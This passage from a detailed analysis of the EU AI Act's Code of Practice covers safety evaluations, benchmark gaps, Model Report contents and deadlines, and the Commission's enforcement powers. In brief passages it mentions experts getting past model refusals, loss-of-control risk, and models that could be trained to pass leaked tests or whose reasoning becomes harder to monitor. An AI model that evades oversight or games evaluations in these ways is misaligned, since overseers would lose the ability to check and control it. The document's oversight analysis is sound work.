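Because a company that wants to sell a model has an interest in finding it safe, Appendix 3.5 also requires independent external evaluators to test it. They must have expertise in the risk and experience with model evaluations, protect the information they receive, and agree to keep commercial secrets. They must not depend on the company for money, operations or management. The Code doesn't explicitly forbid paying them, but an evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer would hardly be independent of it.

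A company is exempt from using external evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model counts as similarly safe or safer compared with a model that has already met the Code's conditions for a reference model. The second is when the company can't find qualified evaluators despite searching early and promptly notifying the candidates it identified. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. A company that relies on the second exemption must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risks are acceptable, which in practice should mean a larger safety margin.

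A public call of 20 business days followed by 20 business days of testing takes eight weeks. If the company in the earlier example started its search when pre-training ended on 30 May, it would have results around the end of July, well before a release on 1 September. But a company that started looking three weeks before its launch couldn't easily claim to have searched early.

The evaluators need adequate access to the model. This can include access to the version with the fewest safeguards, because testing a model that refuses every dangerous request doesn't show what it could do if someone removed the refusals. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' tests without their permission, so that it can't learn the questions and train the model to pass.

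Measure 3.5 separately requires the company to give enough external evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions after release, again unless the model is similarly safe or safer. If the evaluators follow certain rules, the company can't retaliate against them for publishing their findings, and it normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

### How well benchmarks cover the risks

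Benchmarks are standard sets of test questions. They are the cheapest way to evaluate a model, and their results are easy to compare. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined how much benchmarks contribute to the assessment the Code requires.

The researchers reviewed the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google and selected five commonly used benchmarks, then added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. Together the six contain 194,955 questions. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions with the capabilities and tendencies each one tests, based on the lists in the Code. Of the three AI models the researchers compared with the experts, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with them best, so the researchers had it label the whole collection. Its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement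 and 0 is what chance would produce.

On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested whether the model makes things up, and 31.2% tested whether it performs reliably. (A question can have several labels, so the shares overlap.) Dangerous capabilities hardly featured:

| Capability | Questions out of 194,955 |
|---|---|
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
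| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 17 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Replicating or improving itself | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |

The researchers also grouped the labels under the four specified risks and calculated 88.2% coverage for harmful manipulation, 1.7% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, 0.8% for cyber offence and 0.4% for loss of control. The manipulation figure is far too high because it consists mostly of questions about made-up facts and social bias, and the researchers often counted a wrong answer to an ordinary exam question as a made-up fact. Only about 0.3% of all the questions directly test manipulation, so the benchmarks cover this risk poorly too.

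The selection of benchmarks makes some of the gaps look larger than they are. It leaves out SecureBio, although the study's own survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic use it, and programming tests, which have some bearing on cyber capabilities. The study also lists 13 capabilities and nine tendencies, while the final Code has 14 and ten. The missing capability concerns serious infringements of fundamental rights.

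The main conclusion holds despite these objections, because Prandi and colleagues claim only that public benchmarks aren't enough on their own. The Code doesn't treat them as enough either, and also lists simulations, attempts by experts to make the model misbehave, and "human uplift" studies, which measure how much better people do a dangerous task with the model's help. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't examine the specialised and often confidential evaluations that companies also commission.

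By 2026, evaluators had gone well beyond question sets, at least for cyber offence. In the AI Security Institute's 32-step simulation, a model has to carry out an attack. But according to IBM's *What a new global AI safety report means for enterprise* (2026), the International AI Safety Report found that safety testing before release has become less reliable. If so, signatories should increase their safety margins, even when their models pass every test.

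### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices align with the Code and with a California law on advanced AI. The new document applies the relevant parts of OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, which remains the basis for how the company manages the most serious risks. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the new framework defines risk tiers, monitoring requirements and an incident response process, and divides threats into separate domains. So far, the framework fits Measure 1.1 quite well.

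OpenAI's definition of systemic risk fits the AI Act less well. Blockport reports that OpenAI uses the term for scenarios in which a model could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. Fixed numbers are easy to apply, but the Act's definition has no minimum number of deaths and includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. A campaign that used a model to deceive millions of voters would be a clear case of harmful manipulation, even if it killed nobody and damaged no property. Likewise, 10,000 cyberattacks costing $200,000 each would do $2 billion of damage, though no single attack would come near the $1 billion threshold.

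If OpenAI uses this definition to decide which risks to assess, its Framework is too narrow for the Code. If it uses the definition only for the most extreme outcomes and has separate criteria for manipulation, there may be no conflict with the Code. The Code allows companies to publish a summary of their Framework with sensitive parts removed, so the unredacted version that OpenAI must give the AI Office may contain more than the public one.

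## Writing, delivering and updating the Model Report

Once a signatory has found a model's risks acceptable, it must justify that finding to the AI Office in a Model Report. Each report normally covers one model. Measures 7.1 to 7.5 of the Code set out the report's contents, and Measure 7.7 sets out its delivery dates.

A company may cover several models in one report if the risk work on one cannot be understood without the others. The report may also refer to documents the AI Office already has. Small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, may give less detail where their limited capacity requires it.

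The Code doesn't define how much detail is enough, apart from a recital that ties it to the level of risk. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* was more specific, requiring enough detail for the AI Office to understand how the company had implemented its risk assessment and mitigation. This is still a good test, and an entry meets it if an expert at the AI Office could use it to find a mistake rather than having to take the company's word.

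### The model and its intended behaviour

Under Measure 7.1, the company gives a high-level description of the model's architecture, training method, data, capabilities and tendencies, and explains how it differs from the company's other models. The company also describes the versions on the market or in use, including how their risks and safeguards differ. The report therefore also covers versions that only the company's own staff use.

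The company must also describe how it has used the model and what uses it expects, including any use in developing, overseeing and evaluating other models. Specific details are much more useful here than a general statement such as "Our engineers use the model internally." For example, if the model writes 60% of the code for training its successor and grades a third of the successor's safety tests, its errors could carry over into the next model.

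Finally, the company specifies which principles the model should follow, how it should prioritise conflicting instructions, and which topics it should refuse. The specification includes the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before a user's first message. The AI Office can compare the specification with the test results to see how far the model falls short. For example, the model may be supposed to refuse cyber requests from unvetted users, but experts may get past the refusals in 12 of 200 attempts.

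### The reasons for going ahead

The core of the report is the justification required by Measure 7.2, in which the company must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, including its safety margins. It must also state the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate this justification, and describe how it made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it.

In the earlier cyber example, the model completed 33 of 100 simulated attacks, and a margin of ten percentage points moved it into Tier 3. An adequate entry would give the 33% result, explain both parts of the margin and show that each Tier 3 safeguard is in place and works. It would include both the failed first round of tests on the refusals and the successful second round. An expert could use these details to object, for instance, that four points is too little to allow for new tools. The AI Office could not check an entry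 that said only that "strong safeguards reduce the cyber risk to an acceptable level".

The conditions should be observable events. The company might write that its justification fails if more than 2% of expert attempts get past the refusals, or if the model's score plus the margin reaches 80%. A vague condition such as "a significant change in the risk profile" is much weaker. It also benefits the company, which must update the report when a condition occurs but can always argue that a vague one hasn't.

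According to the law firm DLA Piper (2024), under the Code's first draft the report was to form the basis of any decision to develop or release the model. Some respondents to the consultation objected that requiring the report to match what the company used internally for a decision would be onerous and would harm internal decision-making. The drafters gave the example of legal departments that might insist on strict approval before staff could research a risk. They dropped the requirement in the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

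A company can therefore use one document to make its decision and write another for the AI Office. The objection about legal departments is reasonable, but the change makes it easier to write the justification after the decision. Measure 10.1 partly remedies this by requiring the company to keep track of its key risk assessment and mitigation decisions so that it can show them to the AI Office on request. The office can then look for differences between those records and the document written for it.

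### Test results and random samples

The information required by Measure 7.3 probably takes up most of the report. The company explains how it identified the risks, what it assumed about the model's use, and how likely and severe it expects the harm to be. It must also compare the risk when all safeguards are in place with the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities. If the difference is large, much depends on the safeguards, and the AI Office should examine them especially closely.

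The company must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks. For each evaluation, it describes the tasks, the scoring and how testers drew out the model's abilities. It also compares scores across model versions and test settings and, where possible, with human performance. A statement like "The model completed 33% of the attacks" gives too little information, because the reader doesn't know whether the model had one attempt or ten at each attack, which tools it could use, or whether a skilled person would have completed 20% or 95%.

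With each relevant evaluation, the company provides at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. For an AI agent, a sample might be the full record of its steps. Because the samples are random, the company can't select only flattering ones. It must also add any particular records that matter for understanding a risk.

Five samples are enough to show what a test looks like, but not to check its results. Suppose a software bug stopped the model in ten of the 100 simulated attacks, and the scoring program counted these as failures. The chance that five random samples include at least one of the ten is only about 42%, compared with about 98% for 30 samples. The AI Office can ask for a sufficiently large number of further samples, and it would be sensible to do so whenever a result is close to the limit of a tier.

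The company also describes the access and resources that its own testers and any external evaluators had. External evaluators may instead send this information directly to the AI Office when the company delivers its report.

### Safeguards, security and plans

The company must describe every safety mitigation, explain why it is sufficiently robust, and state its limitations. One limitation the Code gives as an example is that training a model on instances of bad behaviour may make such behaviour harder to recognise in future.

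For security, the report contains the Security Goal, the measures against theft, an explanation of how those measures meet the goal, and a justification for any measure used in place of one listed in the Code.

In the report, the company also describes at a high level how it intends to develop the model further over the next six months, how future versions and more advanced models may differ, and which new safeguards it plans. The AI Office can use this information to prepare for the next release. Under one of the Code's recitals, such plans are subject to change, so a company that abandons them hasn't broken a promise.

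### External reports and changes in the field

Under Measure 7.4, the company includes or links to any available reports from external evaluators and outside security reviewers. The company must respect confidentiality agreements and let the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. Including a report doesn't imply that the company agrees with it.

The company must explain its choice of external evaluator or, if none took part, which of the two exemptions applied. Writing only "No suitable evaluator was available" gives too little detail. An adequate entry would include when the company published its call for evaluators, how long the call stayed open, who applied and why each applicant was unsuitable.

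The second draft also required the company to state in the report where it disagreed with external assessors' recommendations. The final Code requires it to say only whether and how their input informed the decision. A company could truthfully answer that it had considered the input, without mentioning that the assessors had advised against release. The AI Office will still learn of that advice if the assessors' report is attached, but a confidentiality agreement could prevent the company from attaching it.

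Measure 7.5 covers AI development more generally. The company must tell the AI Office if its work on the model materially changes the risk landscape in a way that matters for assessing or mitigating risks under the Code. For example, it might have found a new way to improve capabilities, a much more efficient architecture, or a technique that makes it easier to train a model across many locations. It might also have noticed that people can no longer follow the model's written reasoning as well as before, which would weaken any safeguard that relies on reading it. The AI Office would struggle to learn most of this from the finished product.

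### Delivery and the interim report

A signatory must give the AI Office access to the Model Report, through a public link or a secure channel, by the time it places the model on the market. It may redact only what national security laws require it to. The signatory may not withhold trade secrets, but the AI Office must treat what it receives as confidential.

The company may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company provides an interim report without delay. The interim report covers only the reasons for going ahead (Measure 7.2) and any changes in the risk landscape (Measure 7.5).

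Take a company with a tighter schedule than the one in the earlier examples. It notifies the Commission on the last permitted day and releases its model on 1 June 2026. Ignoring public holidays, its calendar looks like this:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 March | The company foresees that its model will cross the compute threshold |
| 16 March | It notifies the Commission |
| 6 April | Latest start for a 20-business-day call for external evaluators |
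| 13 April | Last day for confirming the Framework |
| 20 April | Last day for giving the AI Office access to the Framework, if confirmed on 13 April |
| 4 May | Latest start for 20 business days of testing |
| 1 June | Release; the full report or an interim report is due |
| 22 June | Last day for a delayed full report |

The dates of 6 April and 4 May are calculated from the periods that the Code gives as examples for finding evaluators and running tests. The Code doesn't set them as deadlines. These dates are unrealistically late, because testing would end on Friday 29 May and the company would have one weekend to analyse the results, decide on the release and write the report.

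A company may want to use the extra three weeks, but they don't give it more time for testing, because it must still finish the full risk assessment before the release. Strictly speaking, it may not get more time for writing either. Commitment 7 requires it to create the report before placing the model on the market, and Measure 7.7 only allows it to delay "providing" the report. But a company with a finished report would have little reason to send an interim one, so the drafters presumably wanted to allow time to complete the text.

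From 1 June to 22 June, the AI Office may have the company's conclusions without most of the evidence. It would know that the company considers the cyber risk acceptable and what margin it used, but the interim report doesn't have to include the test descriptions, the samples or the external evaluators' reports. Those three weeks could matter a lot if the company has made the model available for download.

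The Code doesn't explain how the AI Office decides whether a company is acting in good faith. There is no application form and no deadline for the office to respond. A careful company would ask the office well before the release. If a company instead assumed that the office would agree and was wrong, its report would have been due on 1 June.

The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) says that a signatory must submit the report before release. This is stricter than the Code, which allows delivery on the day of release, or up to three weeks later if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith.

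### How the deadline changed during drafting

The European Commission published the first draft of the Code of Practice on 14 November 2024 (*Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024). The second followed on 19 December, according to the French news site ActuIA (*Code of Good Practices for General-Purpose AI*). The second draft required companies to deliver the report by the time they placed the model on the market and encouraged them to share it two weeks earlier.

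The drafters explained that they had chosen this date because providers worried that having to submit a report might suggest that approval was needed before release. They therefore clarified that the report was due at market placement, "not before". Providers also feared that the rules on external assessors could become a de facto system of pre-approval. When the drafters revised those rules, they responded that the assessors' results would reach the AI Office only with the Model Report, and that providers were free to disagree with any recommendations.

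In the final version of July 2025, the drafters dropped the encouragement to deliver early and allowed companies to deliver late. In the calendar above, a company following the second draft's advice would have sent its report on 18 May. Under the final Code it can wait until 22 June, five weeks later. The change is substantial because two weeks with the full report would have given the AI Office a realistic chance to raise questions before the release, even without the power to approve it.

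### Updating the report

Under Measure 7.6, a company must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. For example, one of the conditions the company stated may have occurred, customers may be using the model in a very different way, or better test methods may have shown that the original assessment was inaccurate.

An incident or near miss involving a similar model can also be a reason to update the Model Report, even if another company developed that model. After the Hugging Face break-in, other signatories with comparable models had good reason to check whether their own reports relied on the same kind of test environment.

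If the company deliberately changes the model in a way that requires an update, it must complete the update and a new full risk assessment before it releases the change. The AI Office may still receive the update after the release, because the company has five business days from confirming the updated report to give the office access. For example, if the company confirms the report on Friday 4 September and gives the model control of users' web browsers on Monday 7 September, the office might not see the report until Friday 11 September.

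The good-faith delay of 15 business days is also available for updates, which would move the date to 2 October. But the Code allows the delay "to facilitate the placing on the market of a model", and this model has been on the market since June, so the AI Office could reasonably insist on the original date.

For all other updates, the company has "a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the grounds for the update. The Code doesn't specify a number of days, but a company whose safeguards have just failed should update its report sooner than one that has read about a slightly better benchmark.

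A company must also provide an updated report at least every six months for each model that is among its most capable on the market. For a model released with its report on 1 June, the first of these updates is due by 1 December. There are three exceptions:

- The model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances (such as the tools it can use) haven't changed since the last report.
- The company will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
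- The model counts as similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk that the company has identified.

The second draft of the Code would have required companies to reassess their models' risks at least every six months. The European Commission's third draft replaced this with updates after material changes, to avoid unnecessary work. The final Code restored the fixed interval, but only for the most capable models. Because leading developers often release new models within six months, they may rarely have to write a periodic update. The loss is limited, because each new model needs its own report and the company must still update the old one if its justification no longer holds.

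Every update includes a changelog with the reasons for the changes, a version number and a date, so the AI Office can see whether a company has widened a margin or dropped a condition.

### Models that are no riskier than an earlier one

Appendix 2 of the Code has lighter rules for a "similarly safe or safer" model, which a company compares with a "safe reference model". The company makes this comparison separately for each risk, so a model can qualify for the lighter rules for biological weapons but not for cyber offence.

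A reference model must meet three conditions. First, either it was on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report. Second, the company must know enough about the model, including its architecture, capabilities and safeguards. Third, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

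A new model counts as similarly safe or safer if:

- the company doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the model could cause the harm
- the model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant, up-to-date lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor improvements that don't materially increase the risk
- there are no known differences between the models, such as weaker safeguards, that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk, and no other reason to expect one

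The reduced requirements typically apply to a smaller, cheaper version of a flagship model. If it scores lower than the flagship on every relevant benchmark and has the same safeguards, the company doesn't need external evaluators, periodic updates or a public summary for it. The company still has to write a Model Report, which must explain why both models meet the conditions.

A company can normally use only its own models as references. To use a competitor's model, it would need all the information necessary for a full risk assessment, including the model's parameters, so it could not use the leading closed models of other companies.

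Under the stricter third draft, the company had to derive the new model directly from the older one, for example by fine-tuning or distillation, and the older model had to have gone through the Code's risk assessment. The final Code drops the first requirement and waives the second for models from before July 2025, so a company can compare a new model with one that was never assessed under the Code. That is defensible if the older model has been in wide use for a year without serious harm, but the Code doesn't require such a record beyond the general condition about reasonable grounds.

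Another weakness is that small improvements can add up. Suppose a reference model completes 33% of the simulated attacks from the cyber example, and three successors complete 36%, 39% and 42%. The company could describe each step as minor and use each model as the reference for the next. But the last model would be in Tier 3, which starts at 40%, while the first was in Tier 2 before the safety margin was applied. The AI Office should therefore compare the latest model with the first in the chain.

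If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. For example, if the company learned on 15 January 2027 that attackers could easily defeat the flagship's safeguards, it would have until 15 July to find another reference model or complete that work for the smaller model. It would still have to keep the risks acceptable in the meantime.

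### What the public can see

The Model Report is confidential unless the company chooses to publish it. Measure 10.2 requires the company to publish a summary, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The company may remove from the summary sensitive commercial information and anything that would make its safeguards less effective.

| Matter | AI Office | Public summary |
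|---|---|---|
| Reasons for accepting the risks | Detailed, with safety margins | Not specifically required |
| Test results | All relevant results, with methods and samples | High-level description |
| Safeguards | All of them, with limitations | High-level description |
| Plans for the next six months | High-level description | Not required |
| Commercial secrets | Included | Company may remove them |
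| Due date | Release, or up to 15 business days later | None |

CSET criticised these rules for significantly reducing public scrutiny of companies' safety practices. The second draft would have required companies to publish at least their Frameworks and their Model Reports or similar documents, with redactions. It suggested a target of five days after release for publishing the reports. Providers complained that publishing Model Reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act.

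The necessity condition could still constrain companies somewhat. Outside researchers regularly find flaws that a company has missed, and they need to know what it has tested, so one can argue that a summary is nearly always necessary for a frontier model. But the company first judges whether one is necessary, and the public can't check that judgement.

Companies typically publish a model card or system card with a major release. The second draft of the Code accepted such a card in place of a summarised Model Report if the card described the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment. Such a card would probably also satisfy Measure 10.2 of the final Code, although the final Code doesn't mention cards.

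A card with only these contents would fall well short of a Model Report. Readers can check a 2026 system card for the items most likely to be missing: random samples from every relevant evaluation, the size of the safety margins, the conditions under which the company would change its mind, and the time and access that evaluators had. A company that leaves these out of its card may still have given them to the AI Office. A long card doesn't prove that the company has met its duties under the Code, because much of the card may be about ordinary performance.

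### The Act's own technical documentation

Annex XI of the Act lists what the technical documentation under Article 53 must contain. Annex XII lists what the information given to companies building on the model must contain.

Signatories of the transparency chapter can use its Model Documentation Form for both. The drafters introduced the form in the European Commission's third draft so that companies could record everything in one place. Artificialintelligenceact.eu lists its main categories:

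- the model's name, version and release date, and its licence and distribution
- its architecture, size, and input and output formats
- intended uses, and the software or hardware that it needs
- the training method and the reasons for design choices
- the source, type, amount and selection of the training data
- the computing power and energy used

The form must be ready before the model goes on the market, and the company keeps it for at least ten years. The company sends it to the AI Office only on request. Companies that build on the model should normally receive their part within 14 days of asking.

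The Annex XI documentation describes how the provider built the model, whereas the Model Report explains why releasing it is acceptable. The two overlap for systemic-risk models because the second section of Annex XI covers evaluation results and, where applicable, the system architecture. The second draft of the Code would have required the provider to include the Annex XI documentation in the Model Report, so the AI Office would have received it automatically. The final Code moved the most detailed parts into Measure 10.1.

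Under that measure, a signatory keeps detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, the evaluations and the safety mitigations, and provides them on request. The AI Office receives a high-level description of the architecture with the Model Report but has to ask for the detailed one. For a model released on 1 June 2026, the signatory must keep this documentation until at least 1 June 2036.

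xAI, which signed only the safety chapter, owes the AI Office a Model Report and must keep the records under Measure 10.1. The obvious remainder under Article 53 is the information about licences, training data and energy.

### Providers that haven't signed

A company such as Meta, which hasn't signed the Code, must still prepare the Annex XI documentation, but it doesn't have to produce a Model Report. Neither the Act nor the Code sets a deadline for it to send its safety reasoning to the AI Office. The office may therefore receive a signatory's full reasoning on release day but have to ask a non-signatory for the same information.

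CSET regards the Code as a useful signal of the depth and rigour the Commission might expect from companies that choose another way to comply. The simplest approach for those companies is therefore to write something close to a Model Report and explain the differences. The gap analysis that the Commission suggests is effectively the same exercise.

A non-signatory might estimate expected damage in euros instead of using risk tiers, and give the AI Office access to complete test logs instead of five samples. The logs are clearly better than the samples. The damage estimate could be adequate for cyberattacks if the company sets its limit in advance and explains its assumptions, but it would work poorly for loss of control because there is hardly any past damage to base it on. The company would need another criterion for that risk, such as a limit on what the model can do without supervision.

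## What the Commission can do before and after a release

The AI Office doesn't have to approve a notification or a Model Report, or even reply. If it wants to know more or wants a company to act, it has to use the powers in Articles 91 to 93 of the Act. It can demand information, test the model, and request changes up to a recall. The Commission can also fine the company under Article 101. It has been able to use these powers only since 2 August 2026.

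### How the documents arrive

The European Commission says on its website that providers must use EU SEND, a secure platform, to submit notifications, incident reports, requests for reassessment, Frameworks and Model Reports. The Act itself doesn't prescribe a channel for notifications.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the detailed rules for evaluations and fines. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. Two of its provisions may affect the deadline for notifying. Time limits under the Act start on the working day after the event, so if a provider learns on a Friday that its model will cross the threshold, the two weeks start on Monday. But a digital document counts as received only on the day the Commission acknowledges it. It isn't clear whether this second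 rule applies to notifications, because the regulation covers evaluations and fines, but a provider that files on the last afternoon risks missing the deadline.

### Requests for information

Under Article 91 (consolidated text, European Commission's *Article 91* page), the Commission may ask a provider for the documentation drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and for any other information it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The Commission can ask without a suspicion or an incident, and without consulting anyone first.

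A request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company beforehand. The company's lawyers can answer for it, though the company remains responsible for any mistakes.

The model in the earlier examples completed 33 of 100 simulated cyberattacks, and its Model Report contains at least five random samples from this test. The Commission could use an Article 91 request to obtain the records of all 100 attempts and the company's internal papers on the release decision. It could ask a non-signatory such as Meta for the same material about a comparable model.

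The AI Office's first requests for information were titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. The title could mislead a provider because, for certain AI systems, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request and risks a fine only if its answer is wrong, according to Mondaq. Article 91 contains no such exception for models. The provider "shall supply the information requested" and can be fined for not doing so.

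AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), a report on the start of enforcement, mentioned that the Commission can interview company staff during investigations. Mondaq places that power, along with the power to inspect a company's premises, in Article 75a, which is about AI systems. Articles 91 and 92 provide for neither. Their absence there may not protect the largest developers much, because the AI Office also supervises systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. An inspection would have to concern the chatbot, but staff who know about the chatbot often know about the model too.

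### Testing the model

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model for two purposes, set out on the European Commission's *Article 92* page. It can check whether the provider complies with the Act if the answers to its information requests were insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. It doesn't have to request information before investigating systemic risks, but the model must belong to the systemic-risk class. In both cases the office must consult the AI Board but doesn't need its agreement.

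The Commission can then demand access to the model, but it must give reasons, set a deadline and mention the fines for refusing. Under the implementing regulation, access can include the source code, the model's parameters, the computers that host it and everything the provider's own employees can reach. The provider may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also have the provider switch off logging so that it can't see which questions the testers ask.

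The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. It can choose members of the scientific panel directly, and finds others through an open call or a procurement procedure. When it assesses their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management or staff, and any contracts with providers during at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, which is probably sensible because few people can test a frontier model well and many of them will have worked for a developer. A provider can object to an expert, but the Commission may end the appointment on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria.

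The industry association CCIA Europe (2026) said in April that the draft of these rules needed "significant improvements". A company has good reason to worry about giving outsiders its model's parameters, which are often its most valuable asset. The final rules require experts to keep information confidential and maintain security protocols throughout their appointment.

Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation limits how long an evaluation may take or stops the provider from selling the model in the meantime.

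### Measures up to a recall

Article 93 gives the Commission three kinds of measures. In the Act's original wording, on SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* (2024) page, it may "where necessary and appropriate" request a provider to:

- take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54
- implement mitigation measures, if an evaluation has given rise to serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level
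- restrict the supply of the model on the market, withdraw it or recall it

The first item doesn't cover Article 55, which contains the special duties for systemic-risk models, so the Commission normally has to evaluate a model before it can ask the company to add safeguards. The third item, by far the most severe, doesn't mention an evaluation. On the wording alone, the Commission could therefore request a recall more easily than a safeguard such as a better filter. In practice, a recall without solid evidence would hardly count as "necessary and appropriate", so the Commission would probably want an evaluation then too.

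Suppose the AI Office tests the model from the cyber example, and its experts get past the model's refusals in 30 of 200 attempts, or 15%, although the company's Framework allows only 2%. The Commission could request that the company strengthen the refusals, or restrict the model to vetted users until it has fixed them.

The AI Office may discuss a measure with the provider before the Commission requests it. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments during these talks, the Commission can make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action under Article 93(3) (DATUREX, 2024). In the example, the company might promise to withdraw access for unvetted users within a week and restore it only after an outside test. The company would then avoid a formal measure, and the Commission would get a promise it can enforce. Under the implementing regulation, the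 Commission can reopen closed fining proceedings if the company breaks its commitments, if the measures don't work, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance. The Commission must give exact reasons for a measure and normally allow the provider at least ten working days to comment beforehand. In urgent cases, it can hear the provider afterwards.

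The Commission depends on the provider to carry out a measure because it doesn't control the servers on which the model runs. The sanction in Chapter V's enforcement rules is a fine.

### Fines, and whether a late notification can lead to one

The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies to providers with turnover above EUR 500 million. A company with EUR 20 billion in turnover could be fined up to EUR 600 million. For a start-up with EUR 40 million in turnover, the maximum is still EUR 15 million, more than a third of its turnover, though any fine must be proportionate.

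The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. There are four grounds:

- infringing "the relevant provisions" of the Act
- failing to comply with an Article 91 request, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
- failing to carry out a measure requested under Article 93
- failing to give access for an evaluation

When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and take into account any commitments the company has made under Article 93(3) or in a code of practice. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which normally grow until the company complies, but only in its rule on calculating amounts. It does not give the Commission the power to impose them. That could matter if a company decided to pay the fine and keep selling its model.

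A late notification very probably falls under the first ground, because Article 52(1) is a provision of the Act and clearly requires providers to notify within a fixed time limit. A provider could argue that "relevant" covers only the substantive duties in Articles 53 to 55, but nothing in Article 101 limits the word to those duties. It would have a better defence if its estimate was reasonable but turned out to be too low, because the Commission would then have trouble showing negligence. A company that notifies three days late would presumably receive a small fine or none, unlike one that hides a model for a year.

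A late Model Report isn't in itself an infringement of the AI Act, because the duty to deliver it comes from the voluntary Code. The Commission could treat the delay as a sign that the company isn't following the Code, then investigate whether it complies with Article 55.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. The provider receives the documents cited in the findings, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file, apart from the authorities' internal papers, but may not share it with the provider. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

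The Commission has five years to impose a fine. If the infringement was continuing, the five years start when it ends. For example, if a provider should have notified by 16 March 2027 but did so on 20 April, the Commission would normally have until April 2032. Each request for information restarts the five years, so a request on 1 June 2028 would extend the deadline to June 2033. The final deadline would be April 2037, unless a court case suspends the period.

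Article 101 didn't apply until 2 August 2026, so a provider that missed its deadline but notified in 2025 has a strong argument that the Commission can't fine it for the delay. A provider that still hadn't notified on 2 August 2026 can't make this argument, because its infringement was continuing.

### Using the powers before release

When enforcement began, Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Article 92 doesn't mention release at all. The answer therefore depends on when the Act's duties begin, and it differs from one power to another:

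| Power | Before the model is on the market |
|---|---|
| Request for information | Yes, at least to check whether a notification was due |
| Evaluation | Only if the Article 55 duties already apply |
| Mitigation measures | Only after such an evaluation |
| Restriction of supply | Possible on the wording, but disputed |
| Urgent interim measure | Yes on the wording, if there is an apparent infringement |
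| Fine | Yes, for a missing or late notification |

The Commission has a strong case for requesting information early. A provider may have to notify before training begins, and the Commission can't check whether it did so correctly without asking about the planned training run. A large developer is also already a provider because of its earlier models, so it can't easily claim that Article 91 doesn't apply to it yet.

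The same argument doesn't extend to evaluations, because checking a notification requires information about chips and training time, and running the model would reveal very little about either. An evaluation before release makes sense only to check the provider's risk assessment, safeguards and security, or to investigate the model's systemic risks. The AI Office can evaluate an unreleased model if the Article 55 duties apply as soon as the model crosses the compute threshold, as the Commission maintains, but not if a general-purpose model and its provider exist in law only once the model is released.

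Stan's claim is therefore correct on the Commission's interpretation but isn't settled law. The Commission itself has sometimes claimed less. Its argument about the Hugging Face incident, which its spokesman Thomas Regnier repeated to AFP according to The New Indian Express, works only if a loss of control affects the EU market, so it wouldn't cover a model that is behaving well in a closed laboratory. Under Article 92, the AI Office has to choose to evaluate a model and have one of the two grounds for doing so, which means there is no routine inspection that every model must pass.

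The Commission's clearest power to stop a release is in Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation. Before opening fining proceedings, the Commission may order urgent interim measures, "including preventing" a model from being made available on the market. It must show a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the provider appears on first examination to have broken the Act.

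This second condition means that if a provider has notified on time, assessed the risks and protected the model, the Commission can't use an interim measure merely because it considers the model too dangerous. It would first have to show that the assessment or safeguards were inadequate. If the Article 55 duties begin only at release, a missed notification is about the only infringement a provider could commit before then.

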